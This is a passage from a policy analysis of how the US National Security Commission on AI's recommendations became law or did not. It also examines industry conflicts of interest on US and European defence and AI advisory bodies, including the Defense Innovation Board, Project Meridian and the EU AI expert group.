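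These comparisons suggest that a commission without Amazon or Oracle would still have asked for more research money, shared computing and help for chip makers. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because each of the three groups had ties to the commission or a stake in what it recommended. The House committee had written the law that created NSCAI and had heard from the commission's members. The chip industry had lobbied for the tax credit, and the academics stood to receive the research money.

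On NSCAI, too, some members besides the executives had an interest in more spending. Griffiths ran a university, and Ford, Mark and Chien worked for research institutions that depend heavily on government money. No one has reported that they had shares at stake, but their employers could expect to benefit from a research budget that doubled every year. Replacing all four executives with professors would probably not have changed the spending proposals, but it might have changed the advice on renting computing power and allowed discussion of antitrust.

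The evidence for capture is uneven. The industry would clearly have done better under the commission's plan, but it is hard to show that the public would have done worse from its proposals on research, chips and visas. The case for capture is more plausible for what the commission left out, such as rules on liability or competition. Even there, critics have to show that such rules would have been worth having in 2021 and that a commission with different members would have proposed them. Competition rules, at least, had some support. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved several bills to restrain dominant platforms, with votes from both parties.

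The commissioners approved the final report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). It is unclear whether anyone stood aside from a particular recommendation. The nine members with no position at the four companies or their parents were willing to sign, and could have outvoted the other six, but they may not have agreed with every page. NSCAI's *Preface* describes commissioners building a consensus, and a member who gets one paragraph softened will often accept the rest.

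Some of that bargaining may be visible in the commission's drafts. The commission put more than 700 pages of draft material online for comment, and a complete draft of the final report dates from January 2021. Anyone could compare that draft with the March version and look for changes that helped or hurt a member's company. But by January the members had worked together for nearly two years, and most of the important choices would already have been in the text.

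The executives may have influenced how Washington received the advice more than what it contained. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said in The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) that people ignore most government reports. He thought the commission's report was different, partly "because of who wrote it."

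## How the commission's recommendations became law, and which did not

NSCAI began changing the law a year before it finished its final report. In March 2020 it published its *First Quarter Recommendations*, timed so that Congress could use them in that year's defence bill. The document ended with an appendix of draft legislation, which the commission's staff had written "primarily for the purposes of the National Defense Authorization Act."

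Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year since the early 1960s, so legislators attach proposals to it that might never get a vote on their own. The act sets policy and authorises programmes, but separate appropriations bills provide the money. This separation helps explain why the commission did well with changes to how the Pentagon hires and organises people but badly with its largest request for funds.

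The commission also had allies on the House Armed Services Committee. James Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, chaired the subcommittee that dealt with emerging technology, and Elise Stefanik was its senior Republican. They had led the effort to create NSCAI in 2018, and in 2020 both sponsored amendments based on its advice.

### One provision from draft to law

The easiest proposal to follow is a steering committee of senior officials who would decide how the military should respond to emerging technology.

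| Date | Step | What the text provided |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | NSCAI publishes its draft | The law itself sets up the committee. Its chairs are the deputy defense secretary, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking national intelligence official |
| 1 July 2020 | Langevin offers an amendment in committee | The law still sets up the committee, but a Pentagon intelligence official replaces the one from national intelligence |
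| 9 July 2020 | The Armed Services Committee reports the bill to the House | Langevin's sections are in the bill |
| 21 and 23 July 2020 | The House and then the Senate pass their own versions | The two chambers must agree on one text |
| 1 January 2021 | The act becomes law over President Trump's veto | The defense secretary may set up the committee, which expires on 1 October 2024 |

The text of Langevin's amendment almost certainly came from the commission. In the amendment papers published by the House Armed Services Committee (2020), it is titled "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA" and its file is named NSCAI_02A. The committee bundled it with dozens of other amendments, on subjects including plague vaccines and underwater ammunition, so members did not vote on it separately.

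The law's final wording matters more than whether Congress copied the commission's text. NSCAI wanted a committee that would exist as soon as the bill passed, but according to a summary of the enacted section, the secretary "is permitted" to establish one. Congress amended the provision in section 216 of the fiscal year 2022 act. A law that only permits a committee can count as a success for the commission even if the committee never meets.

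Members of Congress also added ideas of their own. NSCAI had asked for the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, to report to the defense secretary or the deputy secretary. Nextgov's *Defense Authorization Act Clears Key Subcommittee in the House* (2020) reported that Langevin said the House bill did this "in line with" the commission's advice. The bill also gave the center a board that included private-sector experts, which was not in NSCAI's draft text, so legislators were evidently willing to create more industry seats without the commission asking for them.

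The commission used the same method for its final report. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees that they had drafted bills and executive orders to "help the President and Congress move rapidly." According to Defense Daily, Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, said that it would spend its last six months on implementation, particularly getting proposals into the next defence act.

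### Nineteen recommendations or thirteen provisions

NSCAI counted 19 of its recommendations in the fiscal year 2021 act, according to the WIRED article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Opening the hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Langevin said that a package based on the March 2020 recommendations had yielded 13 provisions, most of them about the workforce.

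The two figures measure different things. Langevin counted provisions from one package, while the commission counted its recommendations wherever they appeared in the act, which could include provisions introduced by others. For instance, MeriTalk listed the National AI Initiative Act among the commission's successes, but Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, had added it to the House bill through a separate amendment.

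The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) gives a much larger number, placing the recommendations in "over 190 laws." This is almost certainly a mistake for 19, the number a former NSCAI spokesperson gave the same newsletter.

Congress passed the 2021 act before the commission's final report came out, so dividing 19 by the number of recommendations in that report would not give a valid success rate. Langevin counted more than 100 recommendations in the report, over 50 of them within his committee's remit. For the following year's bill, the House committee adopted nearly a dozen amendments from the commission, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. Those amendments can't simply be added to the 19, because committee approval is an early stage.

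In section 247 of the fiscal year 2022 act, Congress required the Pentagon to report on its response to the commission's final report. According to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, the Pentagon had to state whether it intended to implement each recommendation. The requirement covered only the recommendations addressed to the Pentagon.

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same 2018 act to advise on cybersecurity, has tracked its results much better. Its co-chairs counted 26 of its recommendations in the 2021 act, according to the Office of Sen. King, and its successor project at FDD, a Washington think tank, has since published regular scorecards. In the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma and Montgomery (2025) judged that about 35% of the commission's 82 original recommendations were fully implemented, down from 48% a year earlier, a loss of roughly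 ten recommendations. FDD (2025) blamed the lost momentum partly on cuts to cyber diplomacy and science programmes and on a lack of stable leadership at key agencies. NSCAI's 19 could have eroded in the same way, but there seems to be no comparable scorecard to show it.

### Chips, the research cloud and export controls

The largest sum that Congress approved in line with the commission's advice was for chip factories. The 2021 defence act had authorised chip subsidies without funding them. In its final report, NSCAI urged Congress to fund them and to add a 40% tax credit for chip manufacturing, as the Lincoln Network, a technology policy group, noted at the time. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion and a 25% credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025.

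The same act wrote a technology directorate at the National Science Foundation (NSF) into law. NSCAI had wanted a more ambitious, independent National Technology Foundation. Its funding table listed about $1 billion to start the foundation, according to Federal Budget IQ (2021). In May 2020, senators had proposed a directorate inside the NSF, and Congress stayed close to their version.

The shared research cloud has taken longer. In March 2020 the commission asked for a task force and a pilot costing $25 million in its first year. The 2021 defence act created the task force, which reported in January 2023 that the full system would need $2.6 billion over six years. In his October 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the NSF to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024. The Congress then in session did not pass a bill to make the resource permanent. Trump revoked Biden's order in January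 2025, but his administration's AI plan that July still supported the resource. Six years after the commission's proposal, researchers had a useful pilot, but the resource still lacked secure long-term funding.

The executive branch acted on export controls without a new law. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to similar limits a few months later. These controls closely resemble what NSCAI had proposed. Jason Matheny, one of its commissioners, joined the Biden White House in 2021, so the proposal may have reached the administration through him as well as through the commission's report.

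Some proposals for new institutions were not adopted. The commission recommended a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government, but Representative Lori Trahan's bill for the academy did not pass. The commission also recommended a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, which Biden did not set up. Neither institution would have cost much. The funding table listed $40 million for the academy.

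### The missing research money

NSCAI's biggest failure was non-defence AI research. It wanted this funding to double every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal year 2026.

In February 2026 members of Congress complained to the White House about the shortfall. They wrote that federal spending on AI over the previous five years totaled only $3.3 billion, "roughly one-tenth of NSCAI recommendations" (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). Their letter cited *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

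The letter misreports its source, CSIS, which gives $3.3 billion as non-defence AI research spending in fiscal year 2025 alone. The mistake may come from the phrase "nearly five years later," which in the original refers to the time since the commission's report. The letter also wrongly compares the 2025 figure with the target for 2026. The commission's target for 2025 was $16 billion, so actual spending was about a fifth of the target.

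A fifth is still a clear failure, but spending did grow. The government had requested $973 million for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2020, and the 2025 figure is more than three times that. Some of the increase may be relabelling. SCSP (2024), a private group that succeeded the commission, complained that the government had no standardised, timely way of reporting its AI research spending.

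Meeting the 2026 target would have taken an almost tenfold increase in a single year. Trump instead proposed cutting all federal research spending by 22%. Congress rejected the deepest cuts but, according to the February letter, gave the main science agencies less than the CHIPS and Science Act had authorised. CSIS reported that his April 2026 budget proposal again included sharp cuts to research.

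Using the defence bill could not solve this problem. Langevin and Stefanik could rewrite Pentagon hiring rules in their own subcommittee, but they had no such power over the budgets of the NSF or the National Institutes of Health, which depend on appropriators who must weigh AI against other spending. Private investment may also have made public funding look less urgent. CSIS put private investment at more than $109 billion in 2024, though it argues that companies underinvest in early research and that government should fund more of it. TechTarget reported that Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, also believed the country had "not yet" made the investments it needed.

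### Would Congress have done it anyway?

A law that matches the commission's advice may have had other causes. Concern about China was already widespread in both parties when the final report appeared, as The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* observed. There is also a selection problem, as in the drug committee studies. The legislators who adopted the advice had created the commission because they already wanted the government to do more about AI.

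Copied text is the best evidence that the commission made a difference. Langevin's amendment required the Pentagon to train 20% of its relevant human resources staff in AI in the first year and another 10% each year until 80% were trained. It let soldiers earn a 24-hour pass for completing an online AI course, and civilians up to eight hours of leave. All of these details are in NSCAI's March draft. Two groups worried about China would be unlikely to arrive independently at the same training schedule and time-off rewards.

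Even so, copying shows only who supplied the wording, not who came up with the ideas. In its *Final Report*, NSCAI thanked congressional staff for working closely with the commission, so some of the ideas it recommended to Congress may have originated there.

On 22 July 2020, the day after the House passed its bill, the commission sent Congress 35 more recommendations, including one for a classified technology annex to the national defence strategy. A Democratic committee staffer told Defense Daily that the annex was not in that year's bill because the recommendations "came out too late to be included." This suggests that Congress was relying on the commission for the idea, since the date of the recommendations would have mattered much less if Congress had been working on it independently.

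The commission's larger successes look less like its own work when compared with earlier or separate proposals. A group of 22 universities led by Stanford called for a similar research cloud in the same month as NSCAI, which acknowledged this in a footnote. Trump's budget had already promised to double non-defence AI research by 2022. Senators introduced a bill for a national AI initiative in 2019. The American government had also pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chip-making machines to China before NSCAI proposed it.

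| Item | Signs of the commission's influence | Other likely causes | Evidence that NSCAI made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training and leave rules | Nearly identical text and unusual details | No rival proposal is known | Strong |
| Steering committee | Nearly identical duties | Congress made it optional | Strong for the idea, weak for any result |
| AI centre's reporting line | Langevin credited NSCAI | Congress was already reorganising the centre | Moderate |
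| Research cloud | Draft text for a task force | Universities made the same request | Moderate |
| Chip subsidies and tax credit | The final report endorsed them | Industry lobbying and a bill from June 2020 | Weak |
| Export controls on chip equipment | Similar design, and a commissioner in the White House | Earlier pressure on the Netherlands | Weak |

The evidence is strongest for the least important items, partly because an odd detail such as a 24-hour pass is much easier to trace than a general belief that America must spend more to beat China. The commission may have strengthened that belief considerably without leaving any text to compare. A better test would need notes from the negotiations over each bill, or interviews with staff who could say which provisions they would have dropped without the commission's support.

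### Did the companies make money from it?

Meredith Whittaker, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, told WIRED that the commission was writing policy that "potentially pulls in hundreds of millions of dollars for big tech." Bajraktari replied that most commissioners did not come from the technology industry and that legislators and agencies had appointed them. The companies mostly avoided the question of conflicts of interest, but Defense One (2021) reported that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had said during the commission's voting that he had abstained from developing some recommendations.

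Few of the provisions traceable to the commission were worth much to its members' companies. The March 2020 draft authorised $2.5 million for the human resources training and $20 million for the online courses, which many universities and firms could supply. A provision to bring in more staff from technology companies through an exchange programme might have been more valuable to the industry, because they would return from the Pentagon knowing how it buys software, a benefit that would not appear in any contract.

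In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four large companies whose executives had served on NSCAI, the right to compete for up to $9 billion of cloud computing work. This contract looks the most suspicious, but it replaced the cancelled JEDI contract, which the Pentagon had begun planning before the commission existed, and the same companies were the obvious bidders.

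The largest chip grants went to Intel, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Micron and Samsung, none of which had an executive on the commission. The cloud companies may gain indirectly if more factories make chips cheaper or their supply more reliable. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that donated resources to the research cloud's pilot. The donations are an expense now, but a student who learns on one company's system may later become its customer.

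The shortfall in research funding probably cost cloud providers far more than any of these provisions earned them. If researchers spent a tenth of their grants on rented computing, the $16 billion target for 2025 would have brought the providers $1.6 billion that year. The actual $3.3 billion would have brought them $330 million, much of which researchers would have spent without the commission.

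Companies may still have gained from the commission's recommendations. Federal contract records list the agency, the supplier and the amount, but generally not the recommendation that led an official to buy something. If NSCAI's advice to look first for commercial AI persuaded a hundred Pentagon offices to buy software they would otherwise have built, the companies would have benefited, but nobody could easily find the connection in those records.

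### The Special Competitive Studies Project

NSCAI closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private organisation that he funds. Bajraktari became its chief executive and Robert Work, the commission's vice-chair, joined its board. Schmidt modelled SCSP on a project that Nelson Rockefeller set up in 1956 and Henry Kissinger led. That project's call for a military build-up is credited with shaping American Cold War strategy.

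SCSP still argues for much of what the commission wanted. In a January 2024 paper, it warned that the United States was "underinvesting in R&D" and that the federal share of research funding had fallen by nearly a third between 2010 and 2019. Its work reaches legislators; for example, the February 2026 letter about the missing research money cites both an SCSP paper and the commission's final report.

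It is normal for former commissioners to promote their proposals, and the cybersecurity commission's successor does the same. But moving from a public commission to a private group removed the safeguards that had applied, however imperfectly, to NSCAI. FACA does not require a private group to balance its membership or open its meetings, and EPIC could not use FOIA to get the group's emails. The group's leaders also do not need a waiver to recommend policies that affect their investments.

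SCSP also lacks the commission's official standing, so a legislator can treat its papers like those of any other think tank. That may be difficult in practice, because the same people are making many of the same arguments, and much of their authority comes from having made them on behalf of the government.

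## Defence boards whose members sell to the military

Eric Schmidt already chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, when he became chair of NSCAI. Defence ministries have long taken advice from people whose companies supply them, because few others know what the equipment can do. But a seat on a defence board is more valuable to a supplier than most other advisory seats.

A company that makes missile guidance systems sells mainly to its own government and needs permission to sell to others, whereas a drug company can sell to thousands of hospitals. If that government decides it needs something else, the product may have no market. Responsible Statecraft (2023), the magazine of a think tank that favours military restraint, put contractors' share of that year's $858 billion American defence budget at $400 billion. Its article was about an eight-member commission on defence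 strategy whose chair, Jane Harman, was also a director of Iridium, a satellite company with a seven-year, $738.5 million Pentagon contract. Iridium replied that its directors followed all relevant ethics rules.

Early knowledge of what the government wants is also more valuable in defence, because competitors can't attend classified briefings. A board member who runs a radio company might learn in a briefing that the army's radios fail under a certain kind of jamming. She can't tell anyone at her company, but she can approve the money when its engineers ask to work on jamming.

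Boards mostly advise on what the military should want, which can matter as much to a company as who wins a contract. Months before anyone submits a bid, officials may decide that a drone must fly for ten hours, which excludes every company whose drones can fly for only eight.

### Richard Perle and the Defense Policy Board

The Defense Policy Board has advised defence secretaries on strategy since 1985. In 2003 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative journalism group, found that nine of the board's 30 members had ties to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defence contracts in 2001 and 2002, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Half of new Pentagon advisory board works for military industry*. That total covers all the defence contracts the companies won, most of which they would have won without ties to the board.

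Perle himself advised Global Crossing, a bankrupt telecoms company that was trying to sell itself to investors from Hong Kong and Singapore. American security officials objected to foreign control of its network. The company agreed to pay Perle $725,000, $600,000 of it only if the government approved the sale. He denied doing anything wrong but resigned as chair in March 2003, and stayed on as an ordinary member until 2004.

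The Pentagon's inspector general cleared Perle in November 2003. One reason was that special government employees who serve no more than 60 days a year face much looser legal limits on representing private clients before their own department, and Perle had served far fewer days. The rules therefore allowed the chair of a board that received classified briefings to accept a success fee from a company that needed the Pentagon's approval.

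### The Defense Innovation Board under Schmidt

Ash Carter, President Obama's last defense secretary, created the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 so that the Pentagon could learn from technology companies. Its members included Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Milo Medin, a vice-president at Google; Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn; and Marne Levine of Instagram. Some members had nothing obvious to sell to the military, such as the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

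Members served as special government employees, so the criminal conflict-of-interest law covered them. Schmidt said he was not allowed to hear about Google's business with the Pentagon. He could still advise the department to use much more commercial technology, which was probably worth more to Google than any contract it had at the time.

Roma Laster, the Pentagon official responsible for making the board follow advisory committee rules, thought her colleagues took the rules too lightly. Carter had also picked Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, for the board. ProPublica reported in 2019 that when the new defense secretary, James Mattis, was about to swear Bezos in at Amazon's headquarters in August 2017, Laster warned Mattis's chief of staff that Bezos had never completed the background check for a security clearance. The department called off the ceremony, and Bezos never joined.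 Laster also challenged Schmidt, and in November the department took her off the board's work. A former official told ProPublica that it did so because she had insisted on the rules.

Much of the board's advice was about personnel. Ferdinando's *Defense Innovation Board Approves Recommendations at Quarterly Meeting* reports that members asked for a new career field in science and technology and a training programme for senior leaders. Neither seems likely to have made money for Google. The board also urged the Pentagon to set up a centre for AI, which it did in 2018, and to adopt large-scale cloud computing. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) lists the cloud advice among the important recommendations the Pentagon adopted.

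Advice on mobile networks overlapped more closely with a member's job. In 2019 Medin and Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist who also sat on NSCAI, wrote the board's study of 5G. They recommended that the Pentagon plan to share some of its radio frequencies with commercial networks. Google, Medin's employer, was then preparing to sell a service that coordinates this kind of sharing. The recommendation had a strong technical case, because much of the world was building 5G on frequencies that the American military occupied. But the board could have asked someone who didn't work for Google to write the study in Medin's place.

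### The JEDI complaints

The best-known complaints about the board concern the JEDI cloud contract, which Microsoft won in 2019. Critics pointed out that in 2017, while the board was pressing for cloud computing, Mattis toured Amazon and Google in August, and his deputy ordered the department in September to speed up its move to the cloud. The Pentagon then announced that a single company would get the whole contract, and Amazon's rivals suspected that it planned to choose Amazon.

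When Oracle sued, it relied mainly on the Amazon ties of three Pentagon employees, none of whom sat on the board. One of them, Deap Ubhi, had worked on the early planning of JEDI while discussing a job at Amazon, which he then took.

Judge Eric Bruggink ruled against Oracle in July 2019. He thought the Pentagon's legal justification for choosing only one supplier was flawed, but that the flaw had not harmed Oracle. The company would have lost anyway because it didn't have the required three approved US data centres, each at least 150 miles from the others. Bruggink also accepted the contracting officer's conclusion that the employees' conflicts had not tainted the tender. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2020.

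The Pentagon's inspector general found in April 2020 that the decision to use a single supplier for JEDI, the department's cloud computing contract, was reasonable. Two officials had broken ethics rules, but neither had affected the result. One, Ubhi, hid his dealings with Amazon, though his part in the work was brief and early. The other worked on JEDI while she owned Microsoft shares. The inspector general could not determine whether President Trump had intervened against Amazon, because the White House limited what witnesses could say.

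Neither the judges nor the inspector general traced the terms of the contract to the board. The sequence of events in 2017 is weak evidence of the board's influence, since most large organisations were moving to the cloud at about that time and the Pentagon had little need for Schmidt to suggest it. The outcome also counts against the theory that the board helped Amazon. Microsoft won, and the board member with the closest tie to the company was Hoffman, a Microsoft director since 2017, to whom the critics paid much less attention.

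The case does show how much a requirement can matter. Only Amazon and Microsoft met the early criteria, so Oracle was eliminated before anyone compared prices. Pentagon staff wrote those criteria, but a board that advises on what a military cloud should do can influence such criteria without discussing a bidder.

### The AI ethics principles

In October 2019 the board approved five ethical principles for military AI: systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable," for example, means that the people who use a system should be able to understand how engineers built and tested it. The board had worked on the principles for about 15 months, holding public sessions and consulting more than a hundred experts. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020.

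A board whose members only wanted to sell AI to the Pentagon would have had little reason to write these principles. Suppliers have to pay for documentation and testing, and an officer who takes the principles seriously may reject a product she would otherwise have bought.

A less flattering explanation is that the members' companies might have gained in the long run, because principles that reassured engineers would make it easier for technology companies to take military work. Employees' protests had already led Google to end its image recognition work for the Pentagon. Both explanations could be true. The principles also carried no penalties, which made them easy to accept.

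The Pentagon slightly weakened the board's text. The board wanted the department to take deliberate steps to "avoid" unintended bias in AI systems, and Esper changed this to "minimize". The board also wanted either a human or an automatic mechanism to be able to switch off a system that unintentionally escalated a conflict. Esper kept the off switch but dropped the reference to escalation. In this case the outside advisers, several of them technology executives, asked for a little more restraint than the officials accepted.

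### Three purges in five years

After losing the 2020 election, Trump fired members of the Defense Policy Board, and Responsible Statecraft notes that Biden then replaced Trump's replacements. At the end of January 2021, Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, suspended the Pentagon's advisory boards, told several hundred members to resign and ordered a review of whether each board was still useful. He was concerned mainly about the rush of late political appointments rather than members' investments.

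The Defense Innovation Board returned under Michael Bloomberg, whose fortune comes from financial data. In January 2025 it recommended a bigger budget for the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, so that the unit could help newer suppliers grow (Albon, 2025, *Trump’s Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*). NSCAI had also wanted more contracts for young companies, and both bodies had many investors and executives among their members.

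Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the Defense Policy Board's members in April 2025, writing that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes," according to NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026). By then, two administrations had cleared out the board three times in less than five years. Members who expect to leave with the secretary have little chance to build independent authority, though removal may harm executives less than career academics because executives still have their companies.

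On 29 January 2026 Hegseth merged the Defense Innovation Board with the Defense Science Board, an older and more technical body. In *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, presents the merger as an end to "indecisive overlapping groups." Overlap does waste time, but the merger also removed the chance for two boards with different members to contradict each other in front of the secretary.

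The merged board has 33 members, of whom 15 have doctorates and eight are retired officers, according to the Department of War's published list. Victoria Coleman and Steven Walker both ran the research agency DARPA, and Walker then became chief technology officer of the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Shaun Maguire is a partner at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in SpaceX. The official list gives ranks and degrees but no employers, so readers have to look up these connections. The board's first tasks were a missile test site in the Pacific and the way the department delivers software, and the software task is probably of more interest to investors.

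### The Defense Policy Board of 2026

Hegseth appointed 15 new members to the Defense Policy Board in mid-2026, with Robert Lighthizer, a former trade negotiator, as chair. Responsible Statecraft counted at least eight with close ties to the defence industry or foreign governments:

| Member | Tie |
|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | His firm has invested in Anduril, Saronic, Skydio and Shield AI, which all have Pentagon contracts |
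| Norm Coleman (vice-chair) | Lobbies for Saudi Arabia |
| Tom Feddo | Founded a national security consultancy |
| Mike Garcia | Former executive at the arms maker Raytheon |
| Blake Masters | Invests in technology start-ups and advises them |
| Michael Pillsbury | Senior fellow at a consultancy that specialises in defence and AI |
| Christopher Williams | Runs a consultancy for large contractors and start-ups |
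| Theo Wold | Senior counselor at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the Pentagon |

The magazine's headline, that half the board "works for military industry," is an overstatement. Coleman's client is a foreign government, Garcia no longer works at Raytheon, and Masters's start-ups may have nothing to do with defence. Nor do the counts of nine members out of 30 in 2003 and eight out of 15 in 2026 show that industry's share has nearly doubled, because the 2003 count covered only ties to companies with defence contracts.

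Andreessen has the most at stake. He is also on PCAST, so he advises both the president and the defense secretary. His seat is legal, but billions of dollars for his firm depend on decisions that the board helps to shape, and the public can't see his financial disclosure form, as Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*. Some of his colleagues may disagree with him. One, the magazine editor Daniel McCarthy, saw "no reason" for the US to join the 2025 war with Iran, and fewer wars would presumably mean fewer weapons orders.

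### Project Meridian

Hegseth gave an even more commercially important job to a group outside both boards. On 30 September 2026 he commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies the military will need. Its co-directors are Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House of Representatives. Musk runs SpaceX, which launches military satellites, and Luckey co-founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

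*Project Meridian* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hegseth's memo lists AI, autonomy, directed energy, robotics and biotechnology as the fields that will change war. Hegseth said the project was "not about developing new strategies or new policies" but about finding the "capabilities we must master." This puts the project closer to purchasing than a strategy board usually is. Luckey is helping to decide what the military should order, and his company, Anduril, depends on military orders, whereas Schmidt's Google earned most of its money from advertising.

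On the same day, Hegseth announced a likely buyer, the new Autonomous Warfare Command. It is due by October 2027 and will have its own budget and purchasing powers, Turse (2026) reported in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the command was meant to cut out oversight that autonomous weapons badly need.

Three campaign groups, including the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), sued on 2 November, arguing that Project Meridian is an advisory committee with no charter, public meetings or balanced membership. They say that more than a dozen members besides Musk and Luckey have large financial interests in its recommendations (POGO's *New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee*).

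The Pentagon responds that the study belongs to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026) reports that a MITRE centre will manage the project and write the final report, and that a spokesperson said MITRE was responsible for the recommendations and applied safeguards against conflicts of interest. The department would not say whether Musk and Luckey were special government employees or contractors. If they are contractors, the criminal conflict-of-interest law generally doesn't cover them, and MITRE's own rules might be the only ones that apply.

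The MITRE argument has some legal support. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit held that FACA did not cover an expert panel that a contractor had assembled for the FDA. But Hegseth commissioned this study himself, and his department announced who would lead it under the department's technology chief, Emil Michael. In *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (Federal News Network, 2026), Scott Amey of POGO said that the department was trying to present the project as "some kind of contractor-like service" and that this did not match the memo. His reading seems better, though a judge might give more weight to who writes the report.

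The case may come too late to matter, because the findings are due on 28 January 2027, 87 days after the groups sued. The similar lawsuit against NSCAI took eight months to produce a ruling on open meetings. The Pentagon has promised a public report with a classified annex. If the annex contains the list of what to buy, outsiders won't be able to check whether SpaceX and Anduril already make the items on it.

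Companies can also influence purchases without going through an advisory board. In August 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, told the Pentagon to provide nearly $244 million for undisclosed Palantir products. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) traces the instruction partly to a new Pentagon programme for business operators. No evidence so far connects the instruction to Wold's seat on the Defense Policy Board, which he had held for only a few weeks.

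### Europe's Group of Personalities

In 2015 the European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, convened a Group of Personalities on military research, which the EU had almost no tradition of funding. Six of the 16 members ran arms companies: Airbus, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica (now Leonardo), Indra, MBDA and Saab. Two more ran large research organisations, Fraunhofer in Germany and TNO in the Netherlands, which could expect to receive some of the research funding. The rest were mostly politicians and policy researchers.

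In February 2016 the group recommended a pilot of €75 million to €100 million over three years, followed by a research programme of at least €3.5 billion between 2021 and 2027. The EU followed this closely:

| | Group's recommendation | Commission's proposal | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot research, 2017–2019 | €75–100 million | €90 million | €90 million |
| Defence research, 2021–2027 | At least €3.5 billion | €4.1 billion | About €2.7 billion |
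| Developing equipment, 2021–2027 | Outside the group's figure | €8.9 billion | About €5.3 billion |

Governments cut the research budget to about three-quarters of what the group had wanted, but the whole European Defence Fund, at almost €8 billion, was more than twice the amount the group had wanted for research. Some of the money went to the advisers' own organisations. Leonardo led the pilot's biggest project, on naval surveillance with drones, which received about €35 million. Indra, Saab, MBDA, Fraunhofer and TNO also took part. These organisations might well have won the project under any system, since few others in Europe could do the work.

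National leaders had called for a pilot before the group did, in December 2013, and by the time the EU settled the budget, Russia had seized Crimea and Britain had voted to leave the EU. Still, the European advisers came much closer to their research target than NSCAI did to its own, most likely because the European Commission had asked for their advice. The Commission drafts the EU's budget, and Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the commissioner who chaired the group, wanted a defence research programme before the group first met. NSCAI had to persuade appropriators who had never asked for its opinion.

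The fund also has a rule against paying for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without meaningful human control. An arms company would be unlikely to request this restriction; the European Parliament pushed for it.

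## Expert groups in the European Union, Britain and the United Nations

Two years after arms companies advised it through the Group of Personalities, the European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethical guidelines for AI. The group had 52 members and worked from June 2018 to July 2020. Roughly half the members came from companies or business associations, including Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch, Airbus and Bayer. Most of the others were academics, with a few from consumer, trade union and digital rights groups. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia.

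The European Commission divides expert group members much as the United States divides advisers into special government employees and representatives. People who join in a personal capacity must act independently and declare their interests, while people who speak for an organisation need not do either. The Commission adopted these rules in 2016, after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had pressed it for more balance and openness.

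*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused journalists' request to see the AI group's declarations because they contained personal data. It was also unclear whether the Commission had checked the declarations.

### The missing red lines

*Ethics washing made in Europe*, by the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, is the best-known account of its work. Metzinger writes that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando spent months drafting "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä then gently asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable", and many industry members, along with others who wanted a more positive document,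 later insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. The guidelines the Commission published in April 2019 listed "critical concerns" instead.

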